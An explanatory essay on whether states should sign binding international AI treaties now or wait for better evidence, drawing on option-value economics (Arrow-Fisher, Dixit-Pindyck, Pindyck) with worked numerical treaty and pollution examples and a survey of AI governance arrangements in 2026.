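# Option value, irreversibility and the timing of binding international AI rules

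## The choice between binding AI rules now and later

States that want international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) can bind themselves now, on thin evidence about what the technology will do, or wait until they know more and risk finding that they can no longer act. In the summer of 2026, a United Nations scientific panel warned that the evidence governments need may reach them too late to use, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026).

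Economists have studied since the 1970s how to decide between taking a step that is hard to reverse and waiting for more information. Examples include building a dam that permanently floods a valley and digging a mine whose costs the firm can't recover. The same tools apply to the timing of an AI treaty, but people who argue about "waiting" on AI often mean different things, and those meanings have to be separated first.

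### What makes a rule binding

Binding rules, unlike voluntary pledges, are obligations that states accept under international law. States usually create them by treaty. Governments negotiate a text and sign it to signal support, but a state takes on the full obligations only after it ratifies the treaty, often following a vote in parliament. The treaty must also enter into force, which normally happens once a set number of states have ratified it. Even before ratification, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires signatories to refrain from steps that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, as the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio explains in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

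A treaty can be legally binding without sanctions to enforce it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, has drawn up a Framework Convention on AI, which its backers call the first binding treaty on AI. Parties must respect principles such as privacy, transparency and equality, assess and reduce the harms of AI systems, and offer a remedy to people whose rights those systems violate. But the convention contains no sanctions, exempts national security, and largely lets each state decide how far private companies must comply. A party can also leave by notifying the organisation's secretary general. *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, in Computer Weekly, reports the view of Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, that a treaty states may opt into is not especially binding. Since states may opt into any treaty, the exemptions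 are a stronger objection. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects them to limit the convention's effect, above all because they cover most private-sector activity, and private companies build the most capable systems.

A stronger rule on AI could take several forms. It might limit training, for instance by capping the computing power used to build a single model, or by requiring developers to pass tests before exceeding the cap. It might ban a use, such as weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Or it might only oblige states to report accidents to one another. Even this mildest rule would take a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious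 incidents to their own government. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the exchange. The rule would also have to define an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash would count.

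### What exists in December 2026

Governments and companies have produced five arrangements that bear on the question, and none of them yet imposes a treaty's full obligations on anyone.

- The Council of Europe convention has 21 signatories and one ratification, that of the European Union, and had not entered into force by late October, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.
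- The UN-backed talks on lethal autonomous weapons will go on for two more years without any commitment to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.
- The United States and China held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, which Global Times covered in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and scheduled the next for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.
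- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several large AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary promise of internal controls and audits, as the law firm Baker Botts sets out in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).
- The UN has a scientific panel of 40 members and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in 2027; Stokel-Walker notes that the UN does not see itself as a legislator.

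The convention is the only one of the five that is already a treaty text. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so three member states still have to ratify. Portfolio reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, classes the convention as "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mostly a signal. Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting AI rules without having to change much at home. Ordinary parliamentary business may explain part of the delay in ratification. Governments may also be hesitating because a conference of the parties will interpret the convention and monitor how states apply it once it enters into force, and they cannot yet know what that conference will expect of them.

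The weapons talks run under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028.

Washington and Beijing still have to set up a channel for AI incidents, but since November they have had an understanding on military use. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither side put this in a written statement after the talks, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither government has explained which operations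 count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A treaty could contain the same sentence, but it would also have to settle what counts as major and how to monitor compliance, or at least give the parties a procedure for doing so.

The White House accord has moved fastest. On 3 December, about two months after the signing, the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date, according to wording CNA quotes in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The convention has been open for signature for more than two years and is not yet in operation. But the accord has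 no formal means of enforcement, and Baker Botts adds that its controls do not seem to apply to the wider industry.

Binding AI rules may not be a real option now. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes any form of globalist regulation of AI. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said in July that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the present climate. These judgements about politics in 2026 may well be right, but governments can still work out whether they would be wise to sign if the climate changed, and what evidence would justify signing.

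### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the timing problem its best-known form in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, few people depend on it and a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody can tell which of its effects will matter. By the time its effects are plain, firms, habits and infrastructure have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge illustrated this with the motor car, whose worst problem, according to an early British royal commission, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

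Both halves of the dilemma appear in the current debate. The UN panel warns that knowledge comes late. The campaigners at the weapons talks fear losing control and want states to act before such weapons become too common to regulate easily.

Collingridge described a tendency for states to learn more about a technology as they lose the power to steer it. How quickly each happens differs from one technology to the next, so the dilemma alone doesn't determine when to act. If states learn early and lose control slowly, they have some years in which they know enough and can still act. If they lose control first, they never have such a period, and waiting for good evidence is in effect a decision against a rule. Collingridge also doubted that better forecasting would resolve the dilemma. He advised preferring decisions that stay easy to correct, which shifts attention from predicting the effects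 of AI to how hard each step would be to undo.

### Four terms and an oak tree

An everyday example helps explain the terms. A householder has an old oak close to the house. It darkens the rooms and fills the gutters, and a tree surgeon would fell it for £2,000.

Felling the oak is irreversible, even though the householder could plant another and wait eighty years. A step is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it is slow or difficult enough to affect the decision to take it. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. A hard pruning, for example, grows back in a few summers. Treaties also vary in how hard they are to reverse. A state can legally leave the Council of Europe convention by sending a letter, though leaving might harm it in other ways.

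The surgeon's £2,000 is a sunk cost because the householder cannot recover it after a change of mind. A decision can involve sunk costs and otherwise be easy to reverse. For example, a state that hires inspectors for an AI treaty can withdraw from the treaty next year, but it cannot recover the salaries it has already paid.

Suppose that the extra light and the clean gutters are worth £5,000 to the householder over the years, after discounting, which means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. Against this stand the fee and, say, £1,500 for the lost shade. The net present value (NPV) of felling is the expected discounted benefit minus the cost:

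£5,000 − £2,000 − £1,500 = £1,500

The net present value (NPV) is positive, which, calculated this way, means that felling the tree now is better than never felling it. A simple rule would be to call the tree surgeon on that basis, but the calculation leaves out the option of felling the tree next spring.

Next spring matters because the householder may have learned something by then that could change the decision. The house may stand on clay, which can swell and crack the walls once a large tree no longer drains it. A surveyor can report on the soil by April. The report is some reason to wait, but only if a bad result would lead the householder to keep the oak. Waiting is also risky, because a winter storm might bring the oak down on the roof, and that would be hard to undo too.

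### Delaying the rule and delaying the technology

Unlike the householder, who can postpone only one thing, states can delay a binding AI rule while development continues, or they can delay development itself. The debate on AI often treats these as the same choice.

If states delay the rule, companies go on training and selling AI systems. Governments can still choose what the rule says, because they have not committed themselves to a definition or threshold that later evidence might show to be wrong. They also keep whatever benefits the new systems bring. But they risk losing the option of having an effective rule at all, because systems spread, people come to depend on them, and some steps are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can collect the copies again. The weapons talks are an example of this kind of delay.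 Diplomats have until 2028 to elaborate on a possible accord, while activists say that armed drones able to strike without human control are already in use in some conflict zones, though not yet widely.

Delaying development keeps a different option open, because states can still decide later whether to allow systems that do not yet exist, and under what rules. But it also delays any benefits from those systems, and the loss can be permanent, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. A country that stops alone may also lose its lead to one that does not. This is a major concern in Washington, where Bessent calls the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

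A single company or state can pause its own AI work without asking anyone, but a pause that also covers its rivals needs an agreement on what must stop and how the parties will check. Anyone who wants to delay development worldwide therefore needs a binding rule soon. The same logic applies within one country. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and says that this "can't wait until 2027". She wants a law passed quickly so that the technology develops more slowly. Someone who wants more evidence before any treaty would delay the rule and let development continue in the meantime. Both can describe their position as caution.

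Early rules differ in how much they slow AI development. A duty to report incidents could take effect while training continued at full speed, and would mainly produce information for later decisions, whereas a cap on training would slow development from the day it took effect. A government could therefore have a strong case for delaying the cap and a weak case for delaying the reporting duty, even though its beliefs about AI are the same in both cases.

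## Why waiting for information can be worth something

The householder with the oak had a reason to wait until April, because the surveyor's report might show that felling the tree would crack the walls. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher brought that kind of reason into cost-benefit analysis in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered wild land that a developer can build on now or later but can never restore, and whose value in its natural state nobody yet knows. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and named it the "irreversibility effect", according to Graham-Tomasi (1985) in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*.

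Analysts commonly replaced each uncertain benefit with its expected value, or probability-weighted average, and approved a project if the total was positive. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, includes himself among the generations of analysts who did this. The shortcut works if a developer must decide now or never whether to build on a piece of land. It fails if the developer can wait to learn what the land is worth, because he will then build in some cases and not in others, and a single average can't reflect that.

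### The treaty example

A small numerical example applies the same reasoning to a treaty. The numbers are illustrative and are not an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

A group of governments, acting as one, can sign a treaty that limits AI development. There are two periods. With probability 0.4, AI is dangerous and the treaty is worth +10 in each period it is in force, because it prevents harm. With probability 0.6, AI is not dangerous and the treaty is worth −4 per period, because it holds back useful technology without preventing any harm. Having no treaty is worth 0. If the governments sign in the first period, they can't leave the treaty in the second. If they don't sign, they can still do so at the start of the second period. Second-period payoffs are not discounted.

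Signing now is worth

0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 8 = 3.2

Never signing is worth zero, so the NPV of signing is 3.2, and the usual rule tells the governments to sign.

Now suppose that they wait, and that by the start of the second period they know for certain whether AI is dangerous. They sign if it is and stay out if it isn't:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.0

Waiting is worth 4.0 and signing now is worth 3.2, so they should wait even though the NPV of signing is positive.

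By waiting, the governments give up the first period of the treaty, which has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6. In return, they avoid spending the second period in a treaty they regret, which would have meant a loss of 4 with probability 0.6, or 2.4 on average. The gain of 2.4 less the loss of 1.6 gives the difference of 0.8. The 2.4 does not depend on the treaty's benefit of +10. Graham-Tomasi describes this avoided loss in general terms as the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would reverse the decision if they could.

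### Quasi-option value and simple option value

To turn the example into a rule, economists need one more value: what waiting is worth if the governments learn nothing in the meantime. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the full comparison in a two-period model. In the treaty example, governments that learn nothing face the same odds in the second period as in the first. Signing then has an expected value of 1.6, which is better than zero, so they sign late and blind. The four values are:

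- V(now) = 3.2, for signing in the first period
- V(learn) = 4.0, for waiting and then deciding with full knowledge
- V(blind) = 1.6, for waiting and then deciding on the old odds
- V(never) = 0, for never signing

Quasi-option value (QOV) is the part of the value of waiting that comes from learning:

QOV = V(learn) − V(blind) = 4.0 − 1.6 = 2.4

Simple option value (SOV) is the value of still being able to act later, even without any news:

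SOV = V(blind) − V(never) = 1.6 − 0 = 1.6

Quasi-option value can never be negative. Write B for what the treaty will be worth in the second period, and E for an expected value. A government that learns nothing has to choose once for all cases, and gets the larger of E[B] and zero. A government that learns B first gets the larger of B and zero in each case separately, and the average of those is its expected payoff. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use a standard result called Jensen's inequality to show that the informed government does at least as well:

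E[max(B, 0)] ≥ max(E[B], 0)

A government can always ignore the news and do what it would have done anyway, so free information can't make it worse off on average. The information has no value if no possible news would change the decision. Suppose the treaty were worth +1 a period, instead of −4, when AI is not dangerous. The governments would then sign regardless of what they learned, and quasi-option value would be zero however good the science became.

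The decision rule follows from the definitions. Added together, QOV and SOV equal V(learn) − V(never), and NPV equals V(now) − V(never). Signing now therefore beats waiting exactly when

NPV > QOV + SOV

In the example, the governments wait because 3.2 is less than 2.4 + 1.6. Leaving out the simple option value of 1.6 would reverse the answer, since 3.2 is more than 2.4. Traeger explains that a decision-maker who turns a project down today loses only the cost of the delay, not the project's whole NPV, because the project may still be available tomorrow.

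### When signing now wins

A positive quasi-option value does not mean that waiting is right. If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, signing now is worth 20p − 8(1 − p), or 28p − 8, and waiting with full learning is worth 10p. Signing now is better when

28p − 8 > 10p, which means p > 4/9

The NPV of signing now turns positive at p = 2/7, or about 0.29. Between 0.29 and 0.44, signing now is better than having no treaty, but waiting is better still. The table shows one case on each side of that range and the base case within it.

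| Probability that AI is dangerous | NPV of signing now | Value of waiting and learning | QOV | SOV | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Sign now |

At a probability of 0.5, the governments should sign at once, even though quasi-option value is still 2.0. The economist Myrick Freeman disputed that quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced the disagreement to a confusion between quasi-option value and the net benefit of waiting. The net benefit can be negative, and in the bottom row it is −1.0. They add that Arrow and Fisher never denied that acting at once could be right. In Arrow and Fisher's original paper, irreversibility lowers the benefits of a step, and the analyst then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs,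 as for any other decision.

Freeman and his critics also agreed that quasi-option value comes out of a calculation that already includes the chance to learn, so an analyst can't estimate it separately and add it afterwards. Someone who worked out 4.0 for waiting in the treaty example and then added 2.4 for "option value" would be counting the same gain twice. The claim that waiting on AI rules "has option value" is therefore almost always true, but it is little help in deciding whether to wait without some idea of what the rule would achieve in the meantime.

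Quasi-option value is also different from what the governments should pay for the information. At a probability of 0.5, they would sign now whether or not a reliable report was due next period, so the report is worth nothing to them. The 2.0 in the table is what the report would be worth if they had already decided to wait. Fisher and Hanemann therefore call quasi-option value a conditional value of information, and show that it is always at least as large as the unconditional value.

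### Dixit and Pindyck's option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) approaches the same problem from finance. It treats a chance to invest as a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step later. A real option resembles a call option on a share, which lets the holder buy at a fixed price and is worth something even when buying today would be a mistake.

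Fisher describes the simplest version, a factory that will make one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs £1,000 to build, none of which can be recovered, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. A widget sells for £100 today. Next year the price will move to £150 or £50, with equal chances, and stay there. Building now brings in £100 this year and expected later sales worth £1,000 today, so the net present value is £100. If the firm waits a year and the price rises, the factory will be worth £1,650, for a profit of £650. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only £550 and the firm won't build. The expected profit from waiting is therefore £325 next year, which is worth about £295 today, or £195 more than building now.

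That £195 is the Dixit-Pindyck option value. It compares the best a decision-maker can do when waiting is allowed with the best that is possible when the choice is now or never:

max(V(now), V(learn)) − max(V(now), V(never))

For the treaty this is 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8.

Fisher argued that this value and the one he had developed with Arrow were formally equivalent. They can't be, because in the treaty example this value is 0.8 and the other is 2.4. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in Fisher's proof and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into two parts. The first is quasi-option value. The second is the value of postponing without learning anything, which can be negative. In the treaty example it is 1.6 − 3.2 = −1.6, and the two parts add up to 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8.

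The two values sometimes coincide, as in Traeger's example of a project that costs 1 and pays back either 2 or nothing, with equal chances. Its NPV and simple option value are both zero, so learning is the only reason to wait, and both methods give it the same value.

The Dixit-Pindyck value is simpler to use as a decision rule. A positive value means waiting, and a value of zero means going by the sign of the NPV. But 0.8 alone doesn't show what the governments are trading off. The 2.4 and the 1.6 are more useful for an argument about AI rules, because people can disagree separately about how much will be learned and whether the treaty will still be on offer.

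Dixit and Pindyck also dropped the two periods and let time run continuously. In their standard model the value of a project drifts up and down at random, so that there is never a day on which all the uncertainty ends. A firm that invests as soon as the value reaches the cost gives up the option to wait and gets nothing for it. It should hold out for a margin, and invest when the project is worth

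β / (β − 1) × the sunk cost

Here β is a number greater than one that depends on the discount rate, the income the firm forgoes by waiting, and how much the project's value fluctuates. Larger fluctuations bring β closer to one and raise the threshold. If the discount rate and the income forgone are both 4 per cent a year and the value fluctuates by 20 per cent a year, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the value fluctuates by 40 per cent a year, the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost.

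The idea of a margin applies to treaties, but the formula itself doesn't, because it was built for values that move like market prices, and the danger from AI is partly a fact that people have yet to discover. In the treaty example, the treaty is worth having once the probability of danger passes 0.29, but the governments should wait to sign until it passes 0.44.

### How much the value of waiting matters

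In some cases quasi-option value is large enough to change a decision. Fisher and Hanemann gave a partly hypothetical example involving a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it is perennial, so a crop bred from it might be cheaper to produce, but only if nobody clears its habitat first. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving the land would bring this benefit and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would pay. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for development and under $0.8 billion for preservation. Even so, quasi-option value came to $328 million. Developers would have to show that building now was better than preserving now by more than that amount, whereas an analyst who ignored learning would accept any margin. Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge "cheating" a little, because botanists had already found the plant.

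There is little field evidence, and it is mixed. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. Uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 respondents about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 per cent of what people would pay for the improvement.

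The treaty example is more like the Costa Rican forest, in that small changes in the basic estimates reverse the answer. Signing now is the better choice if the probability of danger is 0.45 instead of 0.40, if the treaty is worth more than 12 a period instead of 10 when AI is dangerous, or if an unnecessary treaty costs less than 3.3 a period instead of 4. Nobody can estimate such quantities for AI that precisely, so two governments could accept the whole theory of option value and still disagree about whether to sign now.

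The base case leaves out discounting, which also affects whether waiting is worthwhile. In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and pays 4 or nothing with equal probability. Waiting is worthwhile there only if a benefit in the next period counts for more than two thirds of the same benefit today. The treaty example has the same cut-off. If a period is one year, almost any government is patient enough to meet it. If it takes ten years to learn whether AI is dangerous, a discount rate of just over 4 per cent a year makes signing now the better choice.

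### Rules that come in degrees

So far the governments could only sign or not sign. Real rules can also be stricter or looser. For example, a cap on computing power can be set lower or higher. This complicates the theory.

Fisher and Hanemann explain how quasi-option value can be understood as a tax on the irreversible step. Governments that ignored the prospect of learning would compare 3.2 for signing now with 1.6 for signing later without learning anything, and they would sign now. A tax of 2.4 on signing early would reduce the 3.2 to 0.8, so they would wait, which is the right decision. In an all-or-nothing choice, this correcting tax equals the value of learning while one waits.

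When the step can be taken in degrees, the two quantities differ. Graham-Tomasi therefore gives the tax its own name, quasi-option tax, and defines it by the extra loss that each further unit of irreversible development would cause in the cases where the developer comes to regret it. In his model, where each further unit of development brings a smaller benefit than the last, a developer who expects to learn still builds less at first than one who doesn't. But Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some conclusions from the all-or-nothing case need changing once intermediate levels are possible. For AI rules, the simple model supports at most the conclusion that the prospect of better evidence may be a reason to start with a looser cap, though not necessarily to have no cap.

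### What the result assumes

The 4.0 for waiting depends on four conditions, and an AI treaty may not meet them.

- **The signature cannot be undone.** The whole quasi-option value of 2.4 comes from the risk of being stuck in a treaty that turns out to be unnecessary. If the governments could leave freely once they learned that AI was safe, they would collect the first period's expected 1.6 and avoid the 2.4 as well, and signing now would win.
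- **Delay costs one period's benefit and nothing more.** If AI is dangerous, the governments lose 10 in the first period, and the treaty then works as well in the second period as it would have done in the first. Arrow and Fisher's wild land stays as it is while the developer waits. AI companies go on building while governments wait, and some of the resulting harm may be permanent. The OECD raises the same difficulty about climate policy, where warming continues while governments postpone a decision.
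- **The truth arrives in time, whatever the governments do.** Fisher and Hanemann call it a "very important assumption" that learning does not depend on what happens in the first period. If nothing arrives, waiting is worth 1.6, half as much as signing now. Partial evidence would put it somewhere between 1.6 and 4.0.
- **Someone acts on it.** In the formula, the governments automatically take the better of two choices in the second period. That is a safe assumption for one landowner with one tract of land. A treaty needs many governments to reach the same conclusion and sign, and if they fail to do so when AI proves dangerous, waiting is worth nothing.

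## Two kinds of irreversibility that pull in opposite directions

Pollution builds up while governments put off a policy to limit it, but acting is also hard to undo. When a government makes coal-fired power stations install scrubbers to remove sulphur from their smoke, the stations can't get their money back if the sulphur turns out to do little harm.

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) separates two kinds of irreversibility. He calls the money spent on scrubbers a sunk cost, which is a reason to wait for better information. When an early policy prevents lasting damage, he calls that a sunk benefit, which is a reason to act before the information arrives. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both, so it can recommend a policy too early or too late.

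### A worked example with pollution

Pindyck imagines an industry that emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage every year it stays in the environment, and 2 per cent of the accumulated stock decays each year. A policy that permanently ends the emissions costs $2 billion, all of it sunk. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the policy prevents damage worth $2.5 billion, so its NPV is $0.5 billion and the usual rule is to adopt it.

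Society can also wait ten years to learn whether the annual damage per ton will be $10 or $30 from then on, with each equally likely. It will then adopt the policy only if the damage is $30.

Acting now has an opportunity cost, because a society that waits keeps its $2 billion for ten years and then has only a one-in-two chance of spending it. A dollar in ten years is worth about 67 cents today, so the saving is

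$2 billion − ½ × 0.67 × $2 billion = $1.330 billion

Acting now also has an opportunity benefit of $1.243 billion. It prevents $0.824 billion of damage from ten more years of emissions. It also prevents another $0.419 billion of expected damage from the emissions society would let continue if the damage per ton then turned out to be low. The benefit is $87 million less than the opportunity cost, so society should wait.

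If the pollutant lasts longer, with a decay rate of 1 per cent instead of 2, the answer changes and society should act now. The opportunity cost stays at $1.330 billion, but the opportunity benefit rises to $1.492 billion. Pindyck attributes the change to greater irreversibility, but part of it comes from the greater total damage that a longer-lasting pollutant does. Halving the decay rate doubles the policy's NPV from $0.5 billion to $1.0 billion, so the example does not isolate the effect of irreversibility.

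The cost of the first step also matters, because a cheap one can be worth taking early even when an expensive one is not. In another version, society can choose how much to cut, and each further ton costs more to eliminate than the last. Waiting is better by $68 million if the first ton costs $4,000, but acting now is better by $76 million if it costs $1,000.

### Why more uncertainty can favour delay

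In Pindyck's example, uncertainty about a danger is a reason to wait, though people often treat it as a reason to act early. He widened the range of possible damage from $10 or $30 a ton to $0 or $40, which leaves the average at $20.

| Decay rate | Possible damage per ton | Opportunity cost of acting now | Opportunity benefit of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
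| 1% | $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.989 billion | Wait |

With the wider range, waiting is better even if the pollutant decays slowly. Society adopts the policy if the damage turns out to be high, whether it waited or not. But if it acted early and the damage turns out to be low, it has wasted its $2 billion, and it regrets this more the lower the damage is. As long as the average damage stays the same, only the good outcome affects the value of waiting, which Pindyck calls the "good news principle".

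The same is true of the treaty example. Suppose the treaty is worth +16 a period instead of +10 if AI is dangerous, and −8 instead of −4 if it isn't. Its average value is still 1.6 a period, so signing now is still worth 3.2. But the value of waiting rises to 0.4 × 16 = 6.4, so its advantage over signing now grows from 0.8 to 3.2.

The worst case still matters. If the treaty is worth +16 when AI is dangerous but still −4 when it isn't, the treaty's average value rises. Signing now is then worth 8.0 against 6.4 for waiting, so governments should sign. New reasons to think that AI could be catastrophic usually raise the average in this way and favour signing, while greater uncertainty that leaves the danger as likely to be smaller than expected as larger favours waiting.

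### What economists found when they combined the two

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Larry Epstein (1980) analyzed in general terms how the prospect of better information affects a first decision. He confirmed that in an all-or-nothing choice, expecting to learn more can only discourage the irreversible step. But many first steps come in degrees, and for those he found that the effect can go either way.

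One of his examples is a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for highways. The planner can still farm an unpaved acre if new information favours farms, or pave it if the information favours highways. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land he should pave now.

Another example is a person who spreads their wealth over three periods without knowing what return their savings will earn in the last one. Spending is the irreversible step. Better information about the return would help the saver use the money well, which is a reason to save more. But it would also make the saver better off later, which is a reason to spend more today. Epstein showed that the prospect of learning leads people to save more if a standard measure of risk aversion is below one, and to save less if it is above one. In the second case, people take more of the irreversible step because they expect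 to learn.

His general test looks at the value of leaving one more unit for later. In a case with only two possible states, write this value as m(p), where p is the probability of danger after the news has arrived. Better information spreads p out. In the treaty example, governments that learn nothing stay at 0.4, while governments that learn everything end up at 1 or 0. Their average belief is still 0.4. More learning therefore leads them to leave more for later if

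0.4 × m(1) + 0.6 × m(0) > m(0.4)

This holds if m curves upwards. The planner's m does, because an extra acre of farmland may be worth nothing but never has to count as a loss. If m curves downwards, more learning leads to less restraint at the start. If it does neither, whether more learning increases or reduces early restraint depends on what kind of information is coming.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, objected that economists had read too much into such tests. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the prospect of learning may still favour flexibility when the condition fails. They described two genuine exceptions as somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice. Their argument restores a presumption in favour of flexibility, but a government can't use it to identify the flexible choice, since waiting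 to regulate pollution keeps money available while regulating early keeps the environment as it is.

Climate economists have faced the same problem. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between emitting too much of a lasting pollutant and investing in control equipment that proves unnecessary. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises Kolstad's results. Faster learning is a reason to emit less at first if a climate policy has no sunk costs, but it could be a reason to emit either more or less if some of the costs are sunk.

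*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) responded to economists who thought that the chance of learning more about warming justified larger emissions cuts now. Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of warming fails Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't show whether those economists were right. When they added learning and irreversibility to an empirical climate model, the prospect of better information justified smaller cuts now under most assumptions. Epstein's saver suggests one possible reason, which is that a government that expects to know more later can wait to make its largest cuts until it knows they are needed, and so has less need to insure against every case today.

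The permanence of the gases may also matter less than it seems. According to *Option values and the timing of climate policy*, permanence adds value to early action as long as there is some chance that governments will want to remove the gases faster than they can. If they would never want to, the difficulty of removing the gases does them no harm.

*Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003) compared the size of the effects. As expected, sunk investment in equipment lowers the best amount to spend at first and long-lasting gases raise it, but sunk investment had the stronger effect. *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher, 2000) had found the accumulating pollutant more important. The two results are compatible because the earlier model had no learning and described the level at which emissions eventually settle.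 The ranking depends on the question, so it would be rash to apply either result to AI.

Pindyck's 2001 paper also contains a model in which society can adopt a permanent policy at any time and the pollutant never decays. Even then, under his central assumptions about uncertainty, society should wait until the benefits are more than twice the cost, because uncertainty about future damage makes waiting valuable. Irreversible harm alone therefore does not justify early action. It also matters how much harm the delay adds, how much of the policy's cost is sunk, and what governments could still do after learning more.

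### Adding both kinds of irreversibility to the treaty example

So far, the treaty example has included only the irreversibility that favours waiting. Two new probabilities add the kind that favours acting early and make the first kind a matter of degree.

- q is the chance of loss of steering during the delay, meaning that a treaty which would have worked stops being able to work. This could happen, for example, if developers publish the weights of dangerous models before the governments sign.
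- r is the chance that the governments can lift a mistaken treaty at the start of the second period.

For now, suppose that signing early prevents loss of steering altogether. The numbers remain illustrative.

Loss of steering matters only if AI is dangerous, because otherwise the governments wouldn't want the treaty anyway. It then costs them the 10 that a late treaty would have been worth. Waiting is therefore worth

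0.4 × 10 × (1 − q) = 4 − 4q

The chance to lift the treaty matters only if AI is not dangerous. It then saves the governments the second period's loss of 4, so signing now is worth

3.2 + 0.6 × 4 × r = 3.2 + 2.4r

Signing now is better if 3.2 + 2.4r is greater than 4 − 4q. Moving the terms around and dividing by 0.8 gives

3r + 5q > 1

If the treaty can never be lifted (r = 0), signing now is better than waiting once the chance of loss of steering (q) exceeds 20 per cent. If r is 0.2, that threshold falls to 8 per cent. If r is above one third, signing now is better even if waiting carries no risk of loss of steering. A one-percentage-point rise in q strengthens the case for signing more than the same rise in r, because losing a treaty they need is worse for the governments than keeping one they don't.

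The break-even point also depends on the spread of outcomes. If r = 0 and the treaty is worth either +16 or −8 a period, as in the more uncertain version with the same average, signing now is the better choice only if q exceeds 50 per cent. The good news principle can therefore outweigh a substantial risk of losing control.

Pindyck also made his pollution policy partly reversible by letting society abandon it after ten years and recover a share of the $2 billion. If the share is below 62.5 per cent, the option to abandon makes no difference, because even in the good case the refund would be worth less than the damage from renewed pollution, so society would keep the policy. With a share of 90 per cent, acting now is worth $98 million more than waiting. A right to leave a treaty may also have little value if states have already paid most of the costs of joining. They might then stay in a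 treaty they would not join again, and r should not include the right to leave as a real way out.

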